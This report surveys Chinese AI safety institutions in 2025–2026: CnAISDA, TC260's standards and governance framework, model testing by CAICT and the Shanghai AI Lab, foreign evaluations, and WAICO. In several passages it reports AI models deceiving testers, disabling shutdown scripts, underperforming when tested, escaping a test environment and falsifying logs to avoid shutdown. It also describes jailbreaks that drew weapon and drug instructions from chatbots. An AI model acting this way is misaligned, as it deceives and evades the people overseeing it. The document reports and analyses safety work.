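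China signed the Paris summit statement, which the United Kingdom and the United States, founders of the first two AI safety institutes, rejected. This is weak evidence that China had become more worried about AI than either country. The statement mainly promoted AI development and treated safety and trust as conditions for benefiting from it, so China agreed to less on catastrophic risk than it had in the Bletchley Declaration. India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

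### The launch of CnAISDA

The China AI Safety and Development Association made its debut at an official side event in Paris on 11 February. It appeared in the summit's list of side events as "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute". More than 60 experts took part, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), and the organisers counted over 140,000 online viewers.

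The association has eight founding members:

- **Universities and research institutes:** Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation.
- **State-backed laboratories:** BAAI, the Shanghai AI Lab and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.
- **Industry ministry think tanks:** CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID).

CCID was the surprising inclusion, since it had done little work on AI safety and is better known for coordinating more than 20 industry bodies, including China's semiconductor association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or represent the development side of the association's mandate. CCID also has an arm that serves the military industry, which could make some foreign institutes wary.

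The association's founding members study and test models. They do not include any commercial developers, which build most models, or the Cyberspace Administration, which can block a model. TC260 is not a founding member either.

Xue Lan chaired the Paris event and presented CnAISDA as the body that would represent China in talks with foreign safety institutes. Andrew Yao said the number of Chinese safety researchers was growing. Tegmark argued that powerful AI systems should have to meet safety standards before release, as medicines and nuclear plants do. Duncan Cass-Beggs, of the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, thought the UN had limited ability to address extreme risks, which depend on the few countries with frontier technology. He saw a worldwide network of safety institutes as the foundation for a broader system.

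At the event, the founders shared a six-point initiative that instead put the UN at the centre and gave the safety institutes a supporting role in discussing common risks and sharing good practice. They also called for scientific agreement on red lines, cooperation against terrorists' use of AI, and help for poorer countries with infrastructure and testing.

Singer and colleagues reproduce the initiative in English and Chinese, and the two versions differ on one of the strongest points. In English, the founders want to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, but the Chinese version includes only early warnings, without thresholds. Thresholds have to be set in advance, as companies promised to do at Seoul. Without them, officials can decide when to give a warning.

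The founders also wanted the international community to be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". That would be hard with the open-weight models that many Chinese developers publish. Fu Ying, who became CnAISDA's main public advocate, defended open release in the South China Morning Post the day after the launch. She accepted that open-source models might be easier to misuse but argued, against Yoshua Bengio, that their transparency helps people find problems. Testing each model before release could reconcile open release with the founders' goal, but CnAISDA had no testers of its own.

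### Government support and the choice of a network

Fu wrote that CnAISDA had been "established with government support", and state media covered the launch extensively. But no official had publicly endorsed it when AI Safety in China reported on the launch that spring. An official from the National Development and Reform Commission later endorsed it publicly, according to AI Frontiers in October 2025. This fits an earlier suggestion by Singer and colleagues that the commission, whose role in AI policy was growing, might be the association's sponsor.

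The official's confirmation is good evidence that Beijing approves of CnAISDA, but it does not show what the association may promise on Beijing's behalf. Approval could range from permission to hold meetings to detailed instructions.

The government avoided picking one of the competing institutions by choosing a network. CAICT kept its testing business, the Shanghai AI Lab kept its platform, and each gained a recognised role in talks with foreigners. A single new agency would have needed staff and money, and the institutions passed over might have had little reason to help it. But no member of the network can order another to share its results or drop a competing project.

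Paul Triolo, writing in the Graylin and colleagues collection on the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference, says Beijing often relies on several overlapping institutions to manage a strategic technology, and gives semiconductors, quantum technology and biotechnology as examples. Canada, France and India had also built their safety institutes from existing organisations, and France and India announced theirs only a month before the Paris launch.

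### What Tsinghua contributes

CnAISDA uses a Tsinghua postal address and telephone number. Most of its best-known leaders also work at the university, and Yao heads another founding member, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. That institute and Tsinghua's I-AIIG organised the Paris launch. When CnAISDA held a meeting in Shanghai in July 2026, three of the four co-hosts were Tsinghua institutes.

Tsinghua probably also supplies much of the labour. CnAISDA had no dedicated staff in October 2025, so people at its member institutions had to do work such as inviting speakers. Singer and colleagues thought that Tsinghua's senior figures might form a secretariat if the association created one.

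This is convenient for foreigners who already know Yao, Xue or Fu, but it also means that CnAISDA gave them less new access than its membership list suggests. A foreign institute that contacts CnAISDA reaches the university it would probably have contacted anyway, although it can now expect an answer on behalf of a group that includes CAICT and the Shanghai AI Lab.

### How it compares with the British and American institutes

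The British and American institutes have examined whether AI systems could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They also study methods such as the safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The table compares them with CnAISDA, using staff and budget figures from 2025.

| Function | British and American institutes | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test frontier models for dangerous abilities | No known tests of its own; several members test models |
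| Research | Have their own technical programmes | Relies on members' projects |
| Standards | Help to write guidance on testing | Promotes standards; members draft them |
| Foreign contacts | One of several duties | Main purpose |
| Staff and budget | Britain: over 100 staff and £50 million a year | No separate staff or budget |
| Power over developers | Test with developers' cooperation; the US centre cannot stop a release | None known |

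The last row shows a smaller gap than the others because CnAISDA has no legal power, but the American centre also depends on companies' goodwill. The larger difference is that British and American officials can bring test results to a meeting, while CnAISDA's representatives have to get them from a member.

Some of those members have produced research relevant to loss of control. In March 2025 Xu Wei, one of CnAISDA's leading figures at Tsinghua, was a senior author of a study that put 12 leading language models through 14,400 simulated decisions in crises such as wars and pandemics. Many of the models chose harmful actions without a malicious prompt and then tried to hide them, and models with stronger reasoning were often more prone to deception. Xu's team published the study as academic research. If CnAISDA had commissioned the study and sent the results to foreign institutes, that would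 have been part of a safety institute's work.

### Activity in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 CnAISDA hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, according to Concordia AI. At the session, the head of a large state-linked think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The theme of the association's public forum was "AI Development and Security", according to *Live* (2025) from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN.

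The association also held panels with foreign experts during the conference and reissued the Chinese companies' safety pledge. AI Frontiers reported that speakers discussed technical ways to verify AI agreements and what could go wrong when many AI agents interact. These subjects were probably new to much of the audience. This was useful work at a conference best known as a showcase for Chinese industry, and it reached a domestic audience that the scientists' meetings at Ditchley and Venice could not.

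CnAISDA held a smaller, more technical meeting in Shanghai on 18 July 2026, during that year's conference. More than 70 people attended the closed session. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) lists among the attendees science officials from foreign embassies and members of conference delegations from Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India.

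Yao opened the meeting with three categories of risk: misuse, loss of control over systems that work on long tasks, and "cognitive erosion". He also presented his Tsinghua team's progress on safety benchmarks and on automating the evaluation of frontier models. Xue spoke about measuring countries' AI capabilities and Xu about safety benchmarks. Xu Jia of the Shanghai AI Lab introduced a "maturity model" for safety, a scale usually used to grade how well an organisation manages something.

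The participants then discussed whether countries could recognise one another's safety standards, and what role bodies such as CnAISDA should play. Mutual recognition would let a Chinese company test a model once and have foreign regulators accept the result, but those regulators would have to trust the tester. Yao argued that open methods and reproducible evaluations are the way to build that trust.

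The organisers announced no joint tests and no agreement to exchange results. They promised that CnAISDA would continue its research on evaluation, promote standards and strengthen contacts with foreign safety institutes. CnAISDA's leaders were still discussing its purpose seventeen months after the Paris launch.

### Outside the institute network

The network that CnAISDA might have hoped to join was also changing. The first director of the American institute resigned soon after Donald Trump returned to office, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The United States had promised the network $11 million, but $3.8 million was to come through its foreign aid agency, which the new administration largely dismantled.

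In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain became its coordinator. The members met again in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first guidance for outside evaluators, which covers how to choose tests, make results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AISI, lists the same ten members as in November 2024.

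CnAISDA was therefore not a member of the network by the time of the Seoul meeting, and there is no public sign that it had joined any of the network's joint tests. India announced a safety institute a month before the Paris launch and is not on the list either, so the members may have been admitting no one rather than rejecting China in particular. CnAISDA's structure is unlikely to have been an obstacle, since the French and Canadian members are also built from existing organisations.

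China can use much of the network's work without being a member, because the network publishes it. Chinese testers can follow the new guidance, just as the Shanghai AI Lab used the British institute's software. But they are less likely to see the most sensitive material. In a post for the network, Canada's institute recommended that evaluators explain their methods but withhold test data on biological or cyber weapons and details of how to defeat a model's safeguards. Governments will share such material, if at all, only with partners they trust.

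### A single contact or a forum without authority

Singer and colleagues think CnAISDA could help even if it adds no new expertise, because it gives foreign institutes a clear point of contact. Before February 2025, a foreign official had to choose among rival Chinese institutions and guess which one Beijing preferred. Singer and colleagues also value the association as a sign that Beijing will discuss frontier AI outside the UN, its usual preferred forum.

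Triolo is more optimistic about the wider system. After the 2026 conference, he wrote that foreigners who kept asking where China's safety institute was may have been asking the wrong question. He sees a division of labour in which the Shanghai AI Lab builds the tools for testing models, while Tsinghua and Zeng's institute in Beijing work out which risks to test for and how to govern them.

That is a stronger argument for China's safety researchers than for CnAISDA. Zeng's institute and TC260, both part of the system Triolo describes, are not among its founding members, and the Shanghai AI Lab would have its testing tools even without the association. Triolo also acknowledges that the lab builds models that compete with those it might evaluate. He found little public evidence that it can legally demand access to models from Alibaba, DeepSeek or other companies before release.

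Sceptics can point to the gap between what the Party called for in 2024 and what appeared in Paris. AI Frontiers described CnAISDA as an engagement platform, not the supervision system many observers had expected after the Third Plenum. Alvin Graylin, who attended the same conference as Triolo, found that loss of control was gaining attention in some safety institutions but remained largely absent from Chinese laboratories' priorities. CnAISDA has no commercial developers among its founders and cannot compel them, so its leaders can change those priorities only by persuading the companies or their regulators.

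In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, and the official summary called for systems of "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". Singer and colleagues take this as a sign that the people behind CnAISDA may be influencing senior leaders. But CnAISDA looks more like a result of the leadership's growing interest in AI safety than the cause of it. The Third Plenum had put AI safety on the national agenda seven months before CnAISDA's launch in Paris, and the government added AI to its national emergency plan only two weeks after the launch.

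The association's usefulness to a foreign government depends on what that government needs. Suppose the British institute discovered that a Chinese model, already available for download, could help an amateur make a pathogen. A call to CnAISDA would reach people who understood the finding and could take it to senior officials, possibly within hours. CAICT or the Shanghai AI Lab could try to reproduce the result. But nobody at CnAISDA could order the developer to withdraw the model or delay the next one. The British would need the Cyberspace Administration to do that, and it is not among the association's founding members.

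## 2024 to 2026: Chinese safety standards and model tests

CnAISDA has no testers of its own, but two of its members, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Lab, test models. TC260, the national committee, writes the standards for how developers should make models safe. Test scores and technical documents are better evidence than speeches of how seriously Chinese institutions take AI safety, because outsiders can compare the scores and documents with what released models do.

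### How a standard is made

A Chinese national standard starts as a committee's proposal. The national standards authority approves the project, companies and research institutes draft a text, and the committee collects public comments before the authority publishes the result. Most are voluntary, but they gain force when a regulator uses them to decide whether a company has met a legal duty. TC260's security requirements for generative AI followed this route. The committee issued them as a technical document in February 2024, and a national standard followed in 2025. Developers use them to prepare for the Cyberspace Administration's pre-release checks.

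Standards for AI agents are at an earlier stage. In February 2026 the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that some versions of the agent OpenClaw were risky, and in March the cybersecurity centre CNCERT warned that instructions hidden in web pages could make it leak data. TC260 then drafted a practice guide covering OpenClaw from installation to removal, as *AI Safety in China #26* describes. Practice guides are quicker to issue than national standards because TC260 can issue them alone. In September 2025 it published one on how to classify and respond to AI incidents, AI Safety in China reported.

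The committee next published a 90-page report on agents in general. It identified 11 threats and proposed eight standards, six of them for the next year or two. Most of the threats are practical, such as leaked data or an agent using tools without permission. But the proposed safeguards include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which AI Safety in China took as a sign of some concern about loss of control.

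### How Chinese work reaches international bodies

China's standards authority represents the country at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC. It can propose that a joint committee turn a Chinese idea into an international standard. Experts from other countries then rewrite the draft, and each national member has one vote. The joint committee on AI, SC 42, held its first meeting in Beijing in April 2018. The American standards body ran the committee's secretariat, and the first chair, Wael William Diab, worked for Huawei at the time.

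Companies can join the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and submit proposals alongside governments. By 2019, the Chinese companies ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom had proposed facial recognition standards there. Critics worried that the standards would spread surveillance technology, since many developing countries adopt the union's standards.

Chinese and American companies have worked together most directly on safety testing at the World Digital Technology Academy, a smaller body based in Geneva. In April 2024 it published two standards. Ant Group employees wrote the standard for testing the security of large language models, and reviewers from Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta checked it. Researchers from Nvidia and Meta helped write the other, on generative AI applications, and its reviewers included Ant, Baidu and Tencent. National delegations did not vote on either text, so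 both carry less weight than an ISO standard. Engineers from rival countries were still able to agree on how to attack a model in a test, though that is easier than agreeing on what score should keep it off the market.

### Three versions of the safety framework

TC260 has published a new version of its most important safety document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, each September since 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the annual updates as a way for the regulator to keep its influence without rushing out new binding laws. The committee brought in the regulator's technical centre, research institutes and companies for version 3.0, released on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

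| Subject | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Future AI might copy itself and seek power | Adds a sudden leap in intelligence; makes prevention a principle | Adds reported cases of models resisting shutdown and deceiving testers |
| Misuse | Weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks | Loss of control over knowledge about such weapons | Cyberattacks that need little skill or that agents carry out alone |
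| Open models | Flaws can spread to products built on a model | Recognises misuse but offers few countermeasures | Users can remove safeguards; some uses prohibited |
| Legal force | Guidance | Guidance | Guidance |

The treatment of loss of control has changed the most. In 2024 the drafters wrote only that they could not rule out a future AI that acquired resources, copied itself and competed with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) instead cites reported cases of models disabling a shutdown script to continue a task, deliberately performing worse when they detected a test, and breaking out of a test environment into real systems. The drafters also warn that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement and may develop faster than people can foresee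 or control.

Version 3.0 is more balanced on open models than Chinese diplomacy usually is. The drafters criticise closed models because outsiders can hardly audit their safeguards, but they also acknowledge that users can strip the safeguards from an open model and that its developer cannot repair every copy. The Carnegie Endowment had found that version 2.0 offered little remedy for the misuse of open models. The new version prohibits some conduct in downloading and using such models, according to the interviewer in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a repost of a state television interview.

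*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance openness and control of these models, and points out that Xi Jinping called for both in the same July speech. Two legal scholars at Tongji University in Shanghai have proposed a permanent centre to assess the risks of open-source models, arguing that China has no adequate way to assess these risks or track where the models spread.

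The framework also covers dangers that few foreign safety researchers would include. Version 3.0 lists other countries' export controls as a supply chain risk, because they could cut China off from chips and software. It also calls innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) of AI governance. The document has passages on deception and self-improvement, but much of it is about China's technological security and growth.

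None of the framework's three versions is law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed on state television about version 3.0, compared it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company. That gives developers a reason to follow it. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, explains that version 2.0 introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious. Assessors consider where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. TC260 was already drafting a national standard for grading AI applications, so the levels could eventually affect what a company has to do.

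### The working group and mutual recognition

Until 2026, the TC260 group that handled most AI safety work also dealt with other new technologies, such as quantum computing. TC260 announced a dedicated AI safety working group, WG9, on 20 March 2026. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab chairs it, and one of his four deputies, Wei Kai of CAICT, had signed the scientists' statement in Shanghai in 2025. Concordia AI later joined the group.

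At the first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou asked members to anticipate frontier risks and to explore ways for countries to recognise one another's test results. For example, before a British regulator could accept a Chinese laboratory's score for a model's dangerous biological knowledge, the two countries would have to agree on the test questions, how hard testers should try to draw out the model's abilities, and who checks the laboratory. Governments have made similar agreements for electrical goods, but an AI model, unlike an appliance, may detect that it is being tested and behave better.

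TC260's six priorities for 2026 include grading AI applications, protecting data and making agents and human-like chatbots safer. None is specifically about loss of control or biological weapons. The committee had also not yet updated the list of planned standards it wrote in January 2025 to carry out version 1.0 of the framework. By the time version 3.0 appeared, official descriptions of the risks had therefore moved well ahead of the standards developers would use.

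### How CAICT tests a model

CAICT runs the most regularly updated of the Chinese safety evaluations that ChinAI compared in 2025. The programme began in April 2024. CAICT invites companies to each round through the industry alliance behind the Chinese safety pledge. In March 2026, companies could register products in five categories, from coding models to smartphones. CAICT scheduled the tests for June and July and planned to issue certificates and publicise the results afterwards.

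In 2025, CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. In one set of tasks, testers described an attack in words and asked the model to write the code. In another, they gave it existing code and asked for a malicious version. A third set tested how well the model could explain code. Testers also tried prompts designed to get around refusals. CAICT then placed each model in one of four risk categories.

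According to AI Safety in China, people without expertise obtained working attack code from the models in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could cause real harm without changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of the more advanced prompt attacks and resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite code maliciously. CAICT rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable".

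Chinese customers would struggle to use these findings because CAICT anonymises most of its results. For example, it reported that one Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 showed a 200% increase in harmful output under pressure from testers, but it did not name the model. Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to register, but it also removes much of the commercial penalty for doing badly.

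CAICT's attention to extreme risks has varied. The first version of its benchmark tested whether models sought power or were hostile to humanity. In 2025 it published results only on coding and on hallucinations, where a model makes things up. All 15 models in the hallucination test hallucinated more than 10% of the time, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*. In February 2026 CAICT released a second version that covers deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these risks.

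A report that CAICT published in November 2025 helps to explain the order. It ranked governance problems by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Loss of control over artificial general intelligence was a "medium-low" priority because CAICT judged it extremely severe but unlikely in the near term. That position is coherent, but it soon looked dated, because ten months later TC260 was citing models that resisted shutdown.

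Chen (2026) reported in July, in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, that the authorities had begun building another state-led benchmark, which will cover large-model risks including data leaks and hallucinations. Frontier developers still have considerable freedom. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan, who served on the UN's advisory body, has explained that Chinese rules do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The rules rely mainly on researchers' ethics and on "timely reporting to the government".

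### The Shanghai AI Lab's yellow and red lines

The Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI wrote a framework in 2025 that is much closer to what Western developers promised at Seoul. It covers seven dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, AI research that escapes supervision, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. For each danger, it sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line to mark an intolerable risk. Developers can release a model in the green zone with routine monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, developers should suspend its development or release.

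When the lab applied the framework to recent frontier models in July 2025, none crossed a red line. All stayed in the green zone for cyberattacks and unsupervised AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for manipulation, and some reasoning models were also in the yellow zone for deception or self-replication. The lab could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and said it would need to do more detailed work.

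The finding on cyberattacks was reassuring only briefly. Late in 2025, researchers from the lab and two partners tested seven models in more realistic conditions and found that none could get past real cyber defences. By August 2026, Zhipu was delaying GLM-5.3 because it was so good at hacking. The lab has kept testing, and in February 2026 it published a revised assessment, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), to keep up with the models' growing abilities. Zhou Bowen, who heads the national working group, is a co-author, so he has overseen tests of the kind that the group's standards would need.

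The lab's red lines are not binding, so a competitor can release a model even if the lab's researchers report that it belongs in the red zone. Chinese companies also do not appear to have adopted the thresholds as their own, since those that signed at Seoul have not published frameworks.

### Concordia's risk monitor

Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in late 2025 to track risks over time. It tests Chinese and foreign models in four areas: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. It gives each model a risk index in each area, which rises as the model becomes more capable of harm and falls as its safeguards improve.

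*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that the highest risk index reached by frontier models rose in all four areas during the first year covered, by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biology, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemistry. The indices for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low throughout, while those for models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen series rose early and then declined. Concordia depends on good relations with Chinese institutions, so its finding that the American models were steadily safer is more credible than the same finding from an American competitor would be.

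The later updates are less reassuring. In May 2026, Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, AI Safety in China announced that the indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of that increase may come from changes in the tests, because Concordia had just moved to a second version of the platform.

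### What foreign testers found

The American testing centre, CAISI, published an evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. When testers used a common technique to get round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI also found that agents built on the DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions.

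In July 2026 CAISI and the British institute tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The tests included ExploitBench, which Zhipu also used for GLM-5.3. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while leading American models that the testers did not name averaged 76.2%.

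The two results measure different things. DeepSeek's model did badly because it was too willing to help an attacker, while Kimi K3's low score means that it would have been less useful to one. That score is little evidence of how well Moonshot's safeguards work. Weak abilities also offer only temporary protection, as GLM-5.3 showed three weeks later. The Straits Times reported that in August Kimi K3 got past the restrictions of a British test environment. TC260 described this kind of behaviour in its framework the following month.

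American government tests of Chinese models warrant some caution, because the government also wants customers to choose American models. CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation measured political bias and cost as well as security. The joint test with Britain is harder to dismiss as promotion of American models, and CAICT's own results for coding models are consistent with CAISI's.

### The dispute over sincerity

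Some foreign scientists regard China as a leader in governing AI, but critics think its safety documents mainly help its image. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, argued this in late 2025 after the journal *Nature* ran an article urging other countries to join China's efforts.

In about five minutes, Colville got DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to give him instructions for making fentanyl, anthrax and explosives. He used a trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier but that OpenAI had long since blocked. OpenAI closed his group's accounts after a single attempt. He also found in DeepSeek's technical papers that its model was up to three times as easy to jailbreak as comparable ones. He argues that if the most regulated AI industry in the world releases models like these, the regulation must be meant for something other than preventing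 such misuse.

Colville's answer is national power. The government wants AI in use across 70% of society and the economy within two years, and local officials have often ignored safety rules to meet Beijing's targets. An expert commentary published with version 2.0 of the framework said the framework would "gain international trust" and help Chinese AI expand abroad. Colville also doubts that Beijing will restrict open models, whatever scientists say about misuse, because these models are central to its industrial strategy.

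The critics can also argue that a regulator able to keep models off forbidden political subjects could presumably have been as strict about anthrax. CAICT itself notes that foreign evaluations focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, and Chinese ones on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. When CAICT and Ant Group tested DeepSeek-R1, they flagged the 6% of its reasoning that touched on sensitive categories as a new "content security risk".

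Those who believe the concern is real can cite documents that Chinese institutions wrote largely for one another. A government interested only in its image would have little reason to let CAICT publish such bad results for Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. Chinese authors also wrote more than 700 technical safety papers between April 2023 and November 2025, by Concordia's count. In one of the more recent papers, researchers from a Beijing university and the state-owned operator China Mobile tested ten frontier models on tasks they could finish only by doing something malicious. Eight misbehaved more than 65% of the time, and some falsified logs to avoid being shut down.

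China also has some binding rules. Since April 2026, universities, research institutes and companies have had to set up ethics committees to review AI projects before they begin. In May the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies issued guidelines that require developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents. A day after version 3.0 came out, the foreign ministry's spokesman also called for safeguards to stop AI "from getting out of control", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

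That same month, however, the ministry dismissed American proposals to slow frontier development as "fearmongering" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). Beijing had the same reason as in Geneva to distrust American limits, and Donald Trump also opposed the idea, so the dismissal was not necessarily hypocritical. But it suggests that Beijing is not concerned enough about loss of control to accept slower development.

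Defenders can partly answer Colville's tests. Open models are harder to protect than closed ones wherever they are made, as the British institute has found, and Mistral and xAI, which are not Chinese, also have poor safety records. Concordia's early data also showed that the risk indices of several Chinese model families had begun to fall. But openness does not explain all of Colville's results, because he tested DeepSeek on its own website, where the company controls the safeguards.

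Much of the disagreement comes from treating China as a single actor. The experts who write TC260's framework and run the Shanghai AI Lab's tests appear to worry about the same dangers as their foreign colleagues, and their work has become more specific as the evidence has grown. The regulator shares some of that worry, but has so far used its strongest power, the check before release, mostly to review content. On this reading, Colville's tests provide a great deal of evidence about enforcement and much less about what the experts believe.

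National self-interest may close some of the gap. The day before version 3.0 appeared, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could threaten China's critical infrastructure. If the government fears foreign models that can hack, it will find it harder to ignore Chinese ones that anyone can download. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that some analysts expected tighter rules on open models. By December, *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) described safety as becoming harder for China's AI industry to treat as a minor concern.

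In November 2026 there were also reports, which gave no timetable, that China was preparing standards to cover AI safety from development to deployment, according to the news aggregator AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026). Critics would have to take such standards seriously if the regulator used them to hold back a popular Chinese model because it helped with a pathogen or deceived its testers. No such case is publicly known, and the best-known safety delay so far, Zhipu's two-week delay of GLM-5.3, was announced as the company's own decision.

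## 2025 and 2026: The United Nations and a new organisation in Shanghai

TC260's standards apply only in China, but in July 2025, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, China proposed a Global AI Governance Action Plan and a new intergovernmental organisation for AI. A year later, 29 governments signed a treaty to found the organisation, but the treaty included few of the Action Plan's detailed ideas on safety.

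### The Action Plan

The Action Plan has 13 parts, which cover innovation, infrastructure and sustainability as well as safety. According to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*, the plan proposes that countries assess AI risks, prepare measures against them and plan for emergencies. It also proposes shared testing platforms with mutually recognised results, and a global framework for exchanging information about threats. A government that caught criminals using a model to attack its hospitals could use the framework to warn others before they suffered the same attack. The scientists who met in London asked for something similar nine months later.

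The drafters also called for more research into how AI systems reach their answers, ways to trace misuse, and technical safety guidelines for open-source developers. The call for guidelines was notable because Chinese diplomats usually promote open release and seldom discuss its dangers.

Concordia AI doubted that the plan would have much effect, because it came from the conference rather than the central government and nobody had named an agency to carry it out. Chinese institutions have since taken up parts of the plan. Zhou Bowen's standards group and CnAISDA both discussed mutual recognition of test results in 2026, though neither announced an agreement with a foreign tester.

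### From proposal to treaty

Premier Li Qiang announced the proposed organisation in his opening speech on 26 July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Officials gave few details at first and described Shanghai only as the tentative headquarters. At a ministerial meeting during the conference, Ma Zhaoxu, a vice foreign minister, invited other countries to help design the organisation.

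Xi Jinping attended the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in South Korea that November. *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026) includes the summit in its account of the preparations for the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 17 June 2026 the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that China was speeding up the work and welcomed all parties (Zhao, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*, 2026). Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement founding WAICO on 16 July, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the ceremony.

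Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, six of them through their diplomats in China, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The table follows the membership list in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, which places Russia in Asia. By November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, one more than SESEC lists.

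| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | North, west and central: Algeria, Cameroon, Republic of the Congo, Senegal. East and south: Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
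| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

The list includes no member of the European Union. It also omits the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, as well as India, which hosted the 2026 AI summit, and Singapore, whose government has brought Chinese and Western safety researchers together. Of the countries on the list, only Kenya belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, and only China builds leading frontier models.

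WAICO is an intergovernmental organisation outside the UN system, and its founding agreement needs three ratifications before it can legally begin. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later the foreign ministry said China was the first to ratify it, according to Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). WAICO therefore still needed two more ratifications almost four months after Xi announced its establishment.

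### The terms of the agreement

Safety has a small place in the agreement. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law in Greece, lists the four purposes in Article 2:

- to develop human-centred AI that is available to everyone;
- to expand cooperation in an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment";
- to narrow the gap between countries in access to AI;
- to address AI's risks together and promote safe, ethical and trustworthy AI.

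Only the last of WAICO's purposes is about safety, and none of the six functions in Article 3 is specifically about it. The first two functions are to match members' needs with suppliers and to help countries build AI capacity, for example by training people. The other four are to coordinate national strategies, rules and technical standards, to encourage joint research and open-source software, to support governance linked to the UN, and to work with other international organisations.

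Members could use the function on rules and standards to agree on safety tests, as the Action Plan had proposed. But Magliveras describes no power to inspect a developer, test a model or require a member to report an incident. Article 3 also limits WAICO to civilian AI, which excludes military uses such as the control of nuclear weapons.

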